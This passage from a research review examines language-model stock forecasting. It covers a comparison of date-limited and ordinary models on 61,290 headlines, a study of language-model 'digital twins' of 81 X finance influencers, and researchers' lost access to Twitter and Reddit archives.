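The cleanest remedy for old data is a model that has never seen later text. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of small models, each trained only on text up to a given year. For each of 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024, these models and some ordinary ones had to say whether the news was good, bad or neutral for the company's shares. The table shows how much higher the next day's return was, in percentage points, when the signal was one standard deviation higher:

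| Model | Text used for training | Difference in next day's return |
|---|---|---|
| PIT-4B | Up to a fixed date | 0.296 |
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary | 0.353 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Ordinary | 0.269 |
| DatedGPT, tuned to follow instructions | Up to a fixed date | 0.283 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, tuned to follow instructions | Ordinary | 0.295 |
| Gemma-3-4B, tuned to follow instructions | Ordinary | 0.261 |

The dated models did about as well as the ordinary ones. Hindsight therefore seems to explain only a small part of small language models' success with headlines, though this may not hold for larger models, which store more. A trader might still be unable to earn these returns, because a headline may report a price move that has already begun, as the Kodak one did ("Kodak Triples"), and the figures don't include trading costs. Lopez-Lira and Tang, who first reported such forecasts with ChatGPT, found that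 the profits declined as more investors adopted language models, much as McLean and Pontiff would expect.

Nobody seems to have run the equivalent comparison for posts. The remaining option is to test a model only on data from after its cutoff, which *Large Language Models* (2024) treats as a matter of choosing the model and research design carefully. But the newest models, which are best at interpreting text, have the least data after their cutoff, often only a few months. Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn against adding a short post-cutoff sample to a long contaminated one as a robustness check, because a short sample is not enough to distinguish skill from memory.

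### Interviewing imitations of influencers

Bowles, Duch and Sorescu (2026), in *Talking to Digital Twins*, avoided the problem by collecting their forecasts live. In June 2025 they chose 81 accounts on X that regularly recommend shares. For each account they built a "digital twin", a language model given the account's profile and recent posts and told to answer as that person would. Almost every day from 14 December 2025 to 15 March 2026, they asked every twin to rate hundreds of S&P 500 companies from 0 (sell) to 100 (buy), and stored the answers before the returns were known.

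Bowles and colleagues' signal is the share of twins that clearly recommend buying a company minus the share that clearly recommend selling it. The twins agreed with the real accounts' recommendations 91.5 per cent of the time when both took a side on the same company and day. This overstates how well the twins match the accounts, because the model was given each account's recent posts and the twins tend to recommend buying anyway. A stricter test picks one public buy recommendation and one public sell recommendation at random and checks whether the twin gave the buy a higher score. The twin did so 77.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 52 per cent when the labels were shuffled.

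The forecasts were strongest for companies that the real accounts had not mentioned, which made up 85 per cent of the observations. When the signal was ten percentage points higher, equivalent to about eight more twins recommending a purchase, the company's return relative to the S&P 500 was 0.24 percentage points higher over five trading days and 0.50 higher over ten. A trader could hold such a position for two weeks, so ordinary trading costs would take only a small part of the gain.

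There is no problem with the timing, but the record is very short. Fifty trading days contain only five separate ten-day periods, so a rise in one group of shares that the twins happened to like could explain the whole result. Bowles and colleagues do not present their work mainly as a trading strategy. They also cite a 2026 benchmark by Li and co-authors in which the apparent advantages of language models as traders often shrank when tested over longer periods and more companies.

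The forecast may not have come from the posts. When an account has said nothing about a company, the twin's opinion must come from its general outlook and from the language model itself. Running the same interviews with no account information, or with the 81 profiles shuffled among the twins, would show how much the influencers add. The twins' optimism about the market as a whole predicted its direction wrongly, which matches Cookson and colleagues' finding that favourable posts come before gains for single shares and losses for the market.

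### Access to old posts

These results have become harder to check since 2023. Lachanski and Pav note that Twitter gave free access to all public tweets when Bollen and colleagues published their study, but that they had to buy the tweets for their own replication. In early 2023 Twitter announced that it would end free access to its programming interface, and its programme for academic researchers ended the same year. Reddit cut off Pushshift, the archive from which many researchers had taken their WallStreetBets data, and then began charging heavy users of its data that summer.

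The change affects old studies as much as new ones. Twitter's rules had generally let researchers share the ID numbers of tweets but not large sets of their text, on the understanding that others could download the tweets again. Without affordable access, a published list of ten million IDs is of little use. Researchers with small budgets can still follow a few dozen accounts, as Bowles and colleagues did, but nobody can rebuild a live record of this kind afterwards, since the posts and the version of the language model may both be gone. The only evidence is then the archive the team saved at the time, and other researchers have to rely on its time stamps.
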